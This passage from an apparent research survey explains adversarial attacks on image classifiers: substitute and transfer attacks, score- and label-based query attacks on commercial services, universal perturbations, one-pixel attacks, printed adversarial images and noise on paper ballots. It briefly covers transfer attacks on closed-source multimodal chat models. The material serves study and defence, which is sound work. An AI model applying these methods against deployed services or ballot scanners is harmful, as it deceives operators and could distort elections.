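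These rates are less alarming than they look. The researchers had trained all the attacked classifiers themselves, mostly on small greyscale images of digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, and the researchers couldn't find out what kind of model Google used, so the highest rates in the table may not come from attacks on CNNs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) objected that nobody had shown the substitute method to work on more varied pictures, such as ImageNet photographs. But the method isn't limited to neural networks. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, reports that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

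The substitute attack also exposed a weakness in some defences. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.4. The fast gradient sign method fooled it 43.29% of the time using the classifier's own gradient, but 71.25% of the time using a substitute's. They argue that the attacker did better without the weights because such training flattens the gradient close to the training pictures without moving the boundaries far away, while the substitute has boundaries in similar places but a usable gradient. Training against larger changes did stop the substitute attack. When they used ε = 0.3 for both training and attack, it succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

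### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, extended tests of transfer between networks to large photographs. They used five CNNs trained on ImageNet (three versions of the ResNet design, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They computed noise on one network and tested it on the other four.

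They also computed noise on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. If *J*<sub>i</sub>(*x′*) is the probability that network *i* gives to the target label for the altered picture *x′*, this attack looks for the picture that minimises

$$-\log\big(\tfrac14 J_1(x') + \tfrac14 J_2(x') + \tfrac14 J_3(x') + \tfrac14 J_4(x')\big).$$

The idea is that noise that fools four different networks probably exploits something a fifth shares with them. The table gives the results for networks that were not used to compute the noise. The size of the noise is the root mean square of the pixel changes.

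| Noise computed on | Goal | Size in grey levels | Success on an unseen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong label | About 23 | 61% to 95% |
| One network | Chosen label | About 23 | 0% to 4% |
| Four networks | Any wrong label | About 17 | 94% to 100% |
| Four networks | Chosen label | About 30 | 11% to 46% |

Untargeted noise thus transfers easily, but targeted noise made using a single network almost never makes another network give the intended label. The noise in these experiments was much stronger than the noise of 2013. Liu and colleagues could fool a network whose weights they had with invisible noise of less than 2 grey levels, but such examples transferred poorly. An attacker who relies on transfer may therefore have to accept visible grain.

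Two groups examined why noise made for one network can fool another. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that the signs of the substitute's gradient matched those of the target's far more often than chance would allow, especially at the centre of the picture, where the digit is. Liu and colleagues found no such agreement between ImageNet networks, whose gradients were almost perpendicular to each other. They then moved a photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the labels that five networks gave at each point. The areas in which the networks gave the correct label had similar outlines, so a long enough step along VGG-16's gradient left all of them. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside its correct area. Faint noise may land in such a hole, which would explain why it fools one network and no other.

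The same map suggests why forcing a chosen label is so much harder. It contained at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels for any network, so an attacker confined to these two directions could not have reached the rest. The map covers only one photograph, so it illustrates the difficulty without measuring it.

Liu and colleagues submitted their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service. They knew nothing about its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the pictures with targeted noise from four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to what they showed, and 18% received labels close to the target. With noise from VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai labeled a photograph of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged which labels were close enough, so the 18% is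 approximate. Unlike the substitute method, this attack required no queries in advance.

Transfer still works on commercial models in 2026, although the leading ones are now chat models that describe a picture in words. The attacker alters one picture so that the model describes it as if it were another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. It reports an average success rate of 66.7%, which is 21.5 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. Such rates depend heavily on how closely the description has to match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, under a strict similarity threshold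 of 0.9, a similar attack succeeded only 3.3% to 12.1% of the time on six slightly older models in their standard mode.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on transfer. If the service returns a score for each label, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, measuring how the scores change, and repeating this for every value. With two queries per value, one with the value raised slightly and one with it lowered, a single gradient for a 299 × 299 colour picture would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries.

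Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. They drew a random pattern *u*, queried the target with the pattern added and with it subtracted, and used the difference between the two scores to weight the pattern. With *m* patterns, a small scale σ and the probability *P* of the target label *t*, the estimated gradient is

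$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Suppose an attacker can see the scores of the four-pixel classifier from the first section, but not its weights, and wants to reduce dog's lead over cat. Adding the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) raises the lead by 3.5, and adding (+1, +1, −1, +1) lowers it by 0.9. Multiplying each pattern by its effect and adding the results gives (2.6, −4.4, 4.4, −4.4) as an estimate of the pixels' sensitivities. The true sensitivities are (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0), so the estimate from two patterns has three of the four signs right. Moving each pixel by one grey level against the estimated signs cuts the lead by 3.5, about half as much as using the true signs would.

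Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate and took a PGD step after each estimate. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet CNN, on 1,000 photographs, with a random target label for each and ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The attack succeeded for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. When they could see only the top label and its score, it succeeded for 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries.

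They also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it into the skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels throughout. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this picture took about 20,000 queries. The noise reached 25 grey levels at some pixels, and the service still returned "snow" and "winter" as well.

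### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the service returns only a label, the attacker has no scores from which to estimate a gradient. The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues therefore starts with a picture that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants and gradually makes it look more like the original. An untargeted attack can start with random pixels, as long as the classifier doesn't give them the original's label, while a targeted attack can start with any picture of the target class.

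In each round the attacker takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and queries the target. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again. The attacker discards any step that brings back the correct label. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the attacker makes them shorter. Over many rounds the picture moves along the boundary until it can get no closer to the original.

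On ResNet-50, the untargeted attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per photograph. DeepFool, which uses the network's weights, needed about 7 runs of the network and 37 gradient computations. The final perturbations were nearly as small as DeepFool's, with a root mean square below a tenth of a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so a real attacker could stop much sooner. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people would clearly see as a cat but the network still labelled "dalmatian". Brendel and colleagues also fooled Clarifai's models for brands and celebrities, although these were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks and the noise was sometimes slightly visible.

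When a classifier returned only a label, Ilyas and colleagues sent 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture and used the number that received the target label in place of the missing score. The extra copies multiplied the number of queries. Their targeted label-only attack succeeded for 90% of 100 photographs, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

### Queries and exact files

In 2018 Clarifai charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its services. At that price the median attack with full scores would cost about $28, and the median label-only attack about $6,500. The attacker pays this for every picture, whereas a substitute, once trained, can produce noise for any number of pictures. A service can also limit how fast a customer sends pictures or look for long series of near-identical ones, though Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers could spread their queries over several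 accounts.

Brendel and colleagues name autonomous cars as a possible target because the cars' internal decisions are hidden. This seems optimistic, since an attacker can't get labels for a million test pictures from a car in traffic and would need a copy of its recognition system to query freely.

All these attacks also submit an image file directly to the model, though the file doesn't always have to arrive intact. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) generates its noise using several publicly available image models and reports that a screenshot of any of its altered pictures is enough to mislead a reverse image search. But a screenshot reproduces the whole altered picture without changing the viewpoint or lighting, and the attacker still needs the original picture in advance.

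## One noise pattern for all images, and one pixel for one image, 2016 and 2017

An attacker who uses L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool has to compute new noise for every picture, and can't start until the picture exists. Attacks that use substitute models or queries don't need the classifier's weights, but they still need new noise for each picture. To attack a classifier that receives pictures from a camera, which records many a second, the attacker would have to intercept each picture, compute its noise and add it before the picture reached the classifier.

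Noise computed for one image works poorly on others. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method to compute noise for a randomly chosen photograph, then added it to other photographs. This noise changed far fewer labels than a pattern of the same L2 size that they built for many photographs at once.

### Building one pattern from many corrections

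They called such a pattern a universal perturbation. If *k(x)* is the label that the network gives to image *x*, the pattern *v* has to meet two conditions:

$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr\big[k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The limit ξ keeps the pattern faint, and δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. The attacker needs the network's weights and a set of training photographs, and proceeds as follows:

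1. Start with an empty pattern, *v* = 0.
2. Add *v* to the first photograph. If this already changes the label, go on to the next photograph.
3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change Δ*v* that takes the altered photograph across a boundary.
4. Add Δ*v* to *v*. If the sum exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
5. After the last photograph, count how many labels *v* changes. If the share is below 1 − δ, go through the photographs again.

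With an L-infinity limit, step 4 is the same projection as in PGD. With an L2 limit, it scales down the whole pattern. For example, if the limit is 2,000 and the pattern has length 2,500, step 4 multiplies every value by 0.8. A correction for one photograph can undo the effect on an earlier one, so a single pass through the photographs may not be enough.

The noise pattern depends on the order of the photographs used to make it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the photographs to make five patterns for GoogLeNet, which looked similar but were almost perpendicular to one another. Blocking one pattern therefore does not block the rest.

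### Fooling rates and transfer

They built patterns for six CNNs from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 others. The limits of 10 grey levels and an L2 length of 2,000 are each about 4% of an average photograph's value on the same measure. The last column of the table shows how often each network's pattern with the 10-level limit worked on the other five networks.

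| Network | Labels changed, L-infinity limit | Labels changed, L2 limit | On the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

These rates are not quite error rates. They count every label that changes, including labels that were wrong to begin with.

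The patterns did at most 2.4 percentage points better on the photographs used to build them than on new ones, so they had barely overfitted. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs. An attacker without the target's weights could compute a pattern on VGG-19, add it to any picture and expect to change the label more than half the time, without querying the target.

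The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker doesn't choose the wrong label. On GoogLeNet, the pattern pushed most photographs towards a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

They also tried to make VGG-F more resistant by training it for five more rounds, with one of ten universal patterns added to about half of the photographs. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the whole procedure, the rate was 80.0%.

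### Why one direction works for many images

A CNN's gradient changes from picture to picture, unlike the four-pixel classifier's, so there is little reason to expect a shared direction. If the boundaries near different photographs had unrelated orientations, the best universal pattern would need to be about as strong as random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an L2 length of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet photographs, ten times their limit.

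To see whether the orientations were related, they computed the shortest step across the boundary for each of many photographs. This step is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They scaled all the steps to the same length and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the steps align with each of a series of perpendicular directions. For CaffeNet, the values fell much faster than for random columns, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the steps.

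They then drew a random combination of the 100 strongest directions, with an L2 length of 2,000, and added it to photographs not used in the calculation. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, while ordinary random noise of the same length changed 10%. The full algorithm reached about 85% because it searches for the best direction instead of taking a random one. This is good evidence that CaffeNet's boundaries share orientations, but it doesn't explain why training produces this pattern.

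Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered the attack relatively easy to carry out in the real world because the attacker only has to add a ready-made pattern. This is true for an image file. If the picture comes from someone else's camera, the attacker doesn't need to know what it will show, but still has to alter every pixel after the camera records it. Brown and colleagues point out that the work on universal perturbations included no physical results.

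### A few pixels, changed by any amount

Other researchers tried to change as few pixels as possible, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked LeNet, an early CNN for handwritten digits, in this way. Their attack requires access to the network's weights and is designed to make the network output a chosen label *t*.

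They begin by calculating how sensitive each of the ten class scores is to each of the 784 pixels. For pixel *i*, let *a*<sub>i</sub> be the sensitivity of the target's score and *b*<sub>i</sub> the sum of the sensitivities of the other nine. Brightening the pixel helps if it raises the target's score and lowers the rest, so each pixel gets the value

$$S_i = \begin{cases} a_i\,|b_i| & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ and } b_i < 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

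The grid of these values is an adversarial saliency map. Because few single pixels meet both conditions, Papernot and colleagues looked for pairs. In their example, one pixel has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, and another has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair's value is about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full white, recalculates the map and repeats until the network outputs *t* or the attack has changed about 14.5% of the pixels.

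The attack started from 30,000 digits and tried all nine wrong labels for each. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 cases, and successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues also showed altered digits to people recruited online and asked whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one. The participants named 90% of the digits correctly when no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. The researchers concluded that people can't perceive the perturbation, but the test measured only whether the digits were still readable. White specks on a black background are easy to see, and a simple measure of the contrast between neighbouring pixels was higher for the altered digits than for the originals.

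### Searching for one pixel by differential evolution

In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only a single pixel of each image. Their attacker sees the probability that the network gives to each class, but not the network's weights. They call the attack black-box, while Brown and colleagues call it white-box.

A CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, the product of 1,024 positions and 16.8 million colours. Su and colleagues searched these with differential evolution, a method that improves a group of candidate solutions by trial and selection. Each candidate consists of five numbers: two coordinates and a red, a green and a blue value. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round, it produces 400 new ones, called children, by the formula

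$$x_{\text{child}} = x_1 + 0.5\,(x_2 - x_3),$$

where *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are different candidates drawn at random. Suppose they are (10, 20, 200, 30, 60), (14, 18, 100, 90, 240) and (8, 24, 180, 30, 200). Half the difference between the last two is (3, −3, −40, 30, 20), so the child is (13, 17, 160, 60, 80), a pixel near the first candidate's with a different colour.

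The attacker then applies the child to the picture and queries the network. The attacker compares each child with only one existing candidate and replaces that candidate if the child does better, so the group can keep several promising positions at once. For a targeted attack, "better" means a higher probability for the target label. The search becomes finer as the candidates become more alike.

In the final version of the paper, Su and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries. A successful attack took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on ImageNet. The attacker has to repeat the search for every picture.

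### Success rates on small and large pictures

The published success rates changed considerably from version to version. They all count attacks that produce any wrong label.

| Version of the paper | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 73.8% | No test |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 41.22% |
| Final version, Kaggle's modified pictures | 67.97% | – |
| Final version, original test pictures | 22.60% to 35.20% | 16.04% |

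The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives yet another figure for the attack, 70.97%, presumably from a different early version.

The two CIFAR-10 figures in the final version differ because they come from different sets of pictures. The higher one is an average for three CNNs on a set from Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, that includes many rotated, blurred or otherwise altered pictures. Su and colleagues included pictures that the networks already misclassified, and treated the network's own label as the correct one. On the original test set, they used only correctly classified pictures, and the three networks were also more accurate and more confident. The 23% to 35% range from that set is therefore the better estimate of how often changing one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2017 that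 one pixel was enough to make networks misclassify most CIFAR-10 images, but the later tests on the original pictures don't support this. Forcing a network to give a chosen label was much harder, with success rates of 3.56% to 6.00% on those pictures.

For ImageNet, the final figure comes from 150 photographs and one network, a version of AlexNet that classifies only 57.26% of unaltered pictures correctly. The wrong labels had an average confidence of 22.91%. Su and colleagues resized the photographs to AlexNet's input size of 227 by 227 pixels before changing a pixel. If an attacker submits a larger file, the service's resizing may blend the changed pixel with its neighbours or drop it. But Su and colleagues didn't give the search more queries for ImageNet's larger pictures, so a longer search might succeed more often.

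On the Kaggle pictures, randomly chosen pixels and colours also fooled the three networks 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the time, which suggests that many of these pictures were already close to a decision boundary. Su and colleagues describe 100 random tries per picture but also mention 80,000 evaluations for each method, so it isn't clear how fair the comparison with differential evolution is.

Su and colleagues argue that a single pixel can be enough, which weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up. But the change to that pixel is large, averaging 133 grey levels in each colour on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. This has the same L2 length as changing each of the picture's 3,072 values by about 4 grey levels. A network can be sensitive both to a large change in one place and to small changes everywhere.

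A convolutional network also spreads a local change. A 3 by 3 filter covers each inner pixel from nine positions, so changing one pixel affects nine sums in the first layer, up to 25 in the next and more after that. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced the disturbance through the layers of ResNet and found that it can cover the whole grid by the end. They also found that pixels next to a vulnerable one tend to be vulnerable too.

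Spreading the change over slightly more pixels makes it less conspicuous. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a similar search that penalises strong changes. The search fooled three kinds of CIFAR-10 network by altering five pixels by an average of 19.39 grey levels per colour channel.

### The cost of confining noise to a region

The one-pixel attacker needs to control only a tiny part of the picture but must have the picture in advance, whereas universal noise covers the whole picture and can be computed before the attacker sees it. The printed patch of late 2017 was both universal and local. Confining a perturbation has a disadvantage, however, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) measured for faint noise fitted to each picture in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*. They attacked Inception-v3 on 50 ImageNet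 photographs with full access to its weights, using a mask to confine the noise to a central region.

The experiments used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small L2 change that causes an error. Each attack could take up to 250 steps. The table gives the average number of steps divided by the average for the whole image.

| Mask setting | PGD success | PGD steps | Carlini–Wagner success | Carlini–Wagner steps |
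|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 82% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1.7 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 4.9 | 82% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 23.6 | 72% | 6.9 |

Reddy and Gujral define the mask setting as the fraction of pixels that the attack may change, but their results for the fast gradient sign method suggest otherwise. That method changes every permitted value by the same amount, so the average change over the picture should be proportional to the area of the permitted region. At the three smaller settings, the average change fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which fits regions with about 57%, 26% and 6% of the pixels. The settings are probably the length of the region's sides as a fraction of the picture's. If so, PGD achieved its 36% success rate by changing about one sixteenth of the picture.

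They present localised noise as less perceptible because the average change over the whole picture fell, by 70% for PGD and 60% for Carlini–Wagner at the smallest setting. But most of the pixels in that average are now unchanged background. If the region covered 6% of the picture, the noise inside it was about five to six times as strong as before. The span between the largest and smallest change also grew, by 289% for PGD and 114% for Carlini–Wagner. The PGD figure is hard to reconcile with the printed settings, which would let the span double at most, but both attacks clearly made stronger changes to compensate for the smaller area.

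The test used only 50 photographs, so Carlini–Wagner's rise from 82% to 88% is a difference of three photographs. The region was always in the centre, where the main object usually is, so these results don't show how well the same noise would work beside the object.

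## Printed photographs of adversarial images, 2016

Until 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks assumed that the attacker could pass a file directly to the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone to test whether the noise would still fool a classifier. They mention one earlier, less systematic experiment that fooled CNNs with photographs of patterns that show no real object.

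Kurakin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights of the target, an ImageNet CNN called Inception-v3, has the original picture in advance and controls every pixel of the print. They did not adapt the noise to the printer or the camera, so they regard their success rates as a lower limit on what a more specialised attack could achieve.

### From file to paper to phone

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" describes three methods of making the noise. The fast method takes one step of size ε, and the basic iterative method takes several small ones. For both, any wrong label counts as a success, even if it is a trivial confusion between similar classes. The iterative least-likely class method is meant to cause more serious errors, so it takes its small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original picture.

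Both iterative methods used a step α of one grey level and took 20 steps when ε was 16 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues tested no larger ε in printed images because people see changes of up to 16 levels as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

The procedure had four steps:

1. They arranged pairs of clean and altered pictures on a page, with a QR code in each corner, and printed it at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh office printer.
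2. They photographed the page by hand with a Nexus 5x phone.
3. Software located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture as a square of the original size. If it couldn't read all four codes, they discarded the photo. This usually cost them 3% to 6% of the pictures, and never more than 10%.
4. Inception-v3 classified both the original files and the cut-out pictures.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed the printed images with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page without measuring the angle or distance. They wanted some random variation because it could destroy adversarial noise that depends on exact pixel values, but they didn't look for extreme conditions.

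### The destruction rate

To measure the loss, they introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation. Let *C(x)* be 1 if the network gives picture *x* its correct label and 0 otherwise. With *x′* for the altered picture and *T* for the transformation, here printing and photographing, the destruction rate over *n* pictures is

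$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x'_k)\big)\,C\big(T(x'_k)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x'_k)\big)} .$$

Suppose an attacker adds noise to ten pictures. The network classifies nine of the originals correctly, and the noise makes it misclassify eight of those nine. When these eight are printed and photographed, the network classifies two of them correctly again, so the destruction rate is 2/8, or 25%. The rate excludes the picture the network misclassified originally and the one it still classified correctly with the noise.

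A photograph can also be misclassified for reasons other than the noise, such as blur. The formula counts these errors as cases where the noise survived, so the noise's own effect can only be measured by comparing photographs of the altered images with photographs of the clean ones.

### The most effective noise survives worst

In one set of tests, Kurakin and colleagues picked 102 pictures for each method and noise limit. The network had to recognise the clean file, and its five most probable labels for the altered file had to exclude the correct one. The researchers also required a confidence of at least 80%. These tests represent an attacker who tries many files on the network and prints only the best.

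The table gives the destruction rate, with the share of clean photographs that the network classified correctly in brackets.

| Method | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.1% (81.8%) | 14.6% (77.1%) | 32.4% (81.4%) | 49.5% (88.9%) |
| Basic iterative | 60.0% (93.3%) | 64.7% (89.2%) | 77.5% (92.2%) | 80.8% (93.9%) |
| Least-likely class | 87.5% (95.8%) | 88.9% (96.0%) | 91.9% (93.9%) | 93.1% (92.2%) |

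At ε = 16, photographing the prints undid only 5.1% of the fast method's successes but 87.5% of the least-likely-class method's. Even at ε = 2, the network still misclassified about half of the fast method's images.

The figures in brackets make the least-likely-class method look even less effective. At ε = 16 the network misclassified 12.5% of the altered photographs, but also 4.2% of the clean ones. At ε = 2 it made slightly fewer errors on the altered photographs than on the clean ones, so there is no sign that any of the noise survived. The fast method's result at ε = 16 also needs some correction, because the network misclassified 18.2% of the clean photographs in that group. The three methods were also tested on different pictures. Confident errors are harder to produce with the fast method's single step, so the filter may have favoured pictures whose classification was easy to change.

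The other set of tests used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each combination, including some that the network misclassified even before they were altered. The table gives the network's accuracy at ε = 16.

| Method | Clean file | Altered file | Clean photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
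| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

On the original digital files, the least-likely-class method lowered accuracy by 78 percentage points and the fast method by 49. In photographs of the printed images, the fast method was the most effective, lowering accuracy by 43 points, compared with 24 for the basic iterative method and 11 for the least-likely-class method. Faint noise can therefore still cause errors after being photographed, though the method that worked best on the files lost the most effect.

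Kurakin and colleagues expected the hand-picked images to survive better than the random ones. They did with the fast method, but they did worse with the iterative methods. At ε = 16, the destruction rate for the basic iterative method was 60.0% for hand-picked images and 40.4% for random ones. For the least-likely-class method, the rates were 87.5% and 72.2%. An attacker who uses these methods can't assume that the image with the most confident wrong label will be the most likely to fool the classifier once printed.

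Printing and photographing an adversarial image also often returned the correct label to the network's top five after the attack had pushed it out. At ε = 16, this happened in 39.4% of cases for the fast method and 97.9% for the least-likely-class method. A program that shows its user several suggestions would therefore often include the right one. The tables don't include how many photographs received the least-likely-class method's target label, so they don't show whether an attacker could choose the label of a printed picture.

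### Why fine noise is lost

Printing and photographing change a picture in several ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues applied five simpler changes by computer to 1,000 adversarial images at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to the adversarial noise, with destruction rates below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression did much more harm, and for the iterative methods the rate could reach 80% to 90%. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, August 2016) examined compression separately.

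Blur disrupts adversarial noise more than a change in brightness does. Suppose the noise adds 16, −16 and 16 grey levels to three pixels in a row. Brightening the whole picture by 20 levels leaves these differences unchanged, and reducing the contrast by a fifth shrinks them to about 13, −13 and 13, along with everything else in the picture. A blur that replaces the middle pixel with the average of all three turns its −16 into about +5, reversing its sign. If the noise had added 16 to all three pixels, the blur would have left the middle pixel's change at 16. JPEG compression also removes fine detail, because it stores rapid variations between neighbouring pixels less precisely than gradual ones.

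The fast method changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε. The iterative methods often change it by less, because a later step can partly reverse an earlier one, and enlarged examples from Kurakin and colleagues show a visibly finer pattern. A small printer or camera error can cancel a change of only 3 levels. Each step also depends on the exact pixel values left by the previous one. The researchers suspect that the iterative methods reach very high confidence through delicate adjustments between pixels, which would explain why the hand-picked images did so badly. Liu and colleagues had found something similar for transfer, where very faint noise made for one network seldom fooled another.

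More recent measurements show that few of a file's exact pixel values reach the model after the image is printed and photographed. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, printed three colourful patterns on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed them with three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed from the file, and the largest difference at any one value was 221 grey levels. They also photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds. From one picture to the next, 78.26% of the pixels changed, and the largest change averaged 75 levels.

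These percentages overstate the damage because they include pixels that are off by only one level. In the 2016 experiment, the network still recognised most clean photographs because errors unrelated to its gradient, like random noise, largely cancel out in the scores.

Visible patterns can also become less effective when printed. Biton and colleagues made patterns to hide five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, from two object detectors. The patterns lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when inserted into the image file, but only to 0.90 when printed as stickers.

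### How far the 2016 result reaches

Kurakin and colleagues also tried their prints on a model they hadn't used to make the noise. They held printed pictures of a washing machine in front of a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that classifies images from the phone's camera. The app recognised the clean print as a washer but mislabelled the altered ones. The demonstration shows only that the attack can transfer to another model through a camera, because they give no success rate.

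The main experiment made the attacker's task much easier because the software used QR codes to locate each picture. The network therefore received the picture upright, filling the frame and almost exactly aligned with the original file. An ordinary camera system has no such markers. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the prints seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the setting as "approximately axis-aligned". *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reuses the destruction rate for photographs taken from different distances.

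The attacker also has to replace the whole view with a print. Someone who wants a camera to misread a washing machine must put a picture of one in front of the lens, because the printed noise doesn't alter the real machine. The attack is therefore more plausible against systems meant to read paper.

### Noise on printed ballots

In U.S. elections that use scanners, voters fill in a small oval, called a bubble, next to a candidate's name, and the scanner decides whether each bubble is empty or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the company that prints the ballots. The attacker adds faint noise to the empty bubbles so that the scanner counts them as votes. Every empty bubble is supposed to look the same, so the attacker knows the image in advance and can reuse the noise. The scanner also keeps the distance, angle and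 light nearly constant.

The researchers trained their own six classifiers because the manufacturers haven't yet published details of theirs. They used the classifiers' weights to compute the noise, printed 500 altered bubbles on an ordinary black-and-white laser printer and scanned them. The table shows how many bubbles each classifier still correctly classified as empty at ε = 16, a noise level the researchers consider invisible on paper. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, and the last two models are transformers.

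| Classifier | File | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 (CNN) | 0% | 96.2% |
| Linear classifier | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT | 0% | 13.6% |
| Twins | 0% | 84.4% |

The noise that fooled all three CNNs in every file thus almost never fooled them on paper. One cause is dithering. A black-and-white laser printer has no grey toner, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which replace the noise's exact grey levels. Dithering also made the scanned bubbles so dark and grainy that the classifiers made more errors even on unaltered ones. Mahmood and colleagues therefore cleaned every scan with a denoising network before classifying it. Their attack did not account for this network, so part of the CNNs' resistance may come from the denoising, and an attack designed with it in mind might do better.

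The researchers calculate that even an attack that works on only 10% of the altered bubbles could shift the result of a close election by about 2.5 percentage points. They assume that the noise is on every ballot, that 12% of voters leave the race blank, and that 30% of voters whose ballots the scanner rejects for a double vote submit them anyway.

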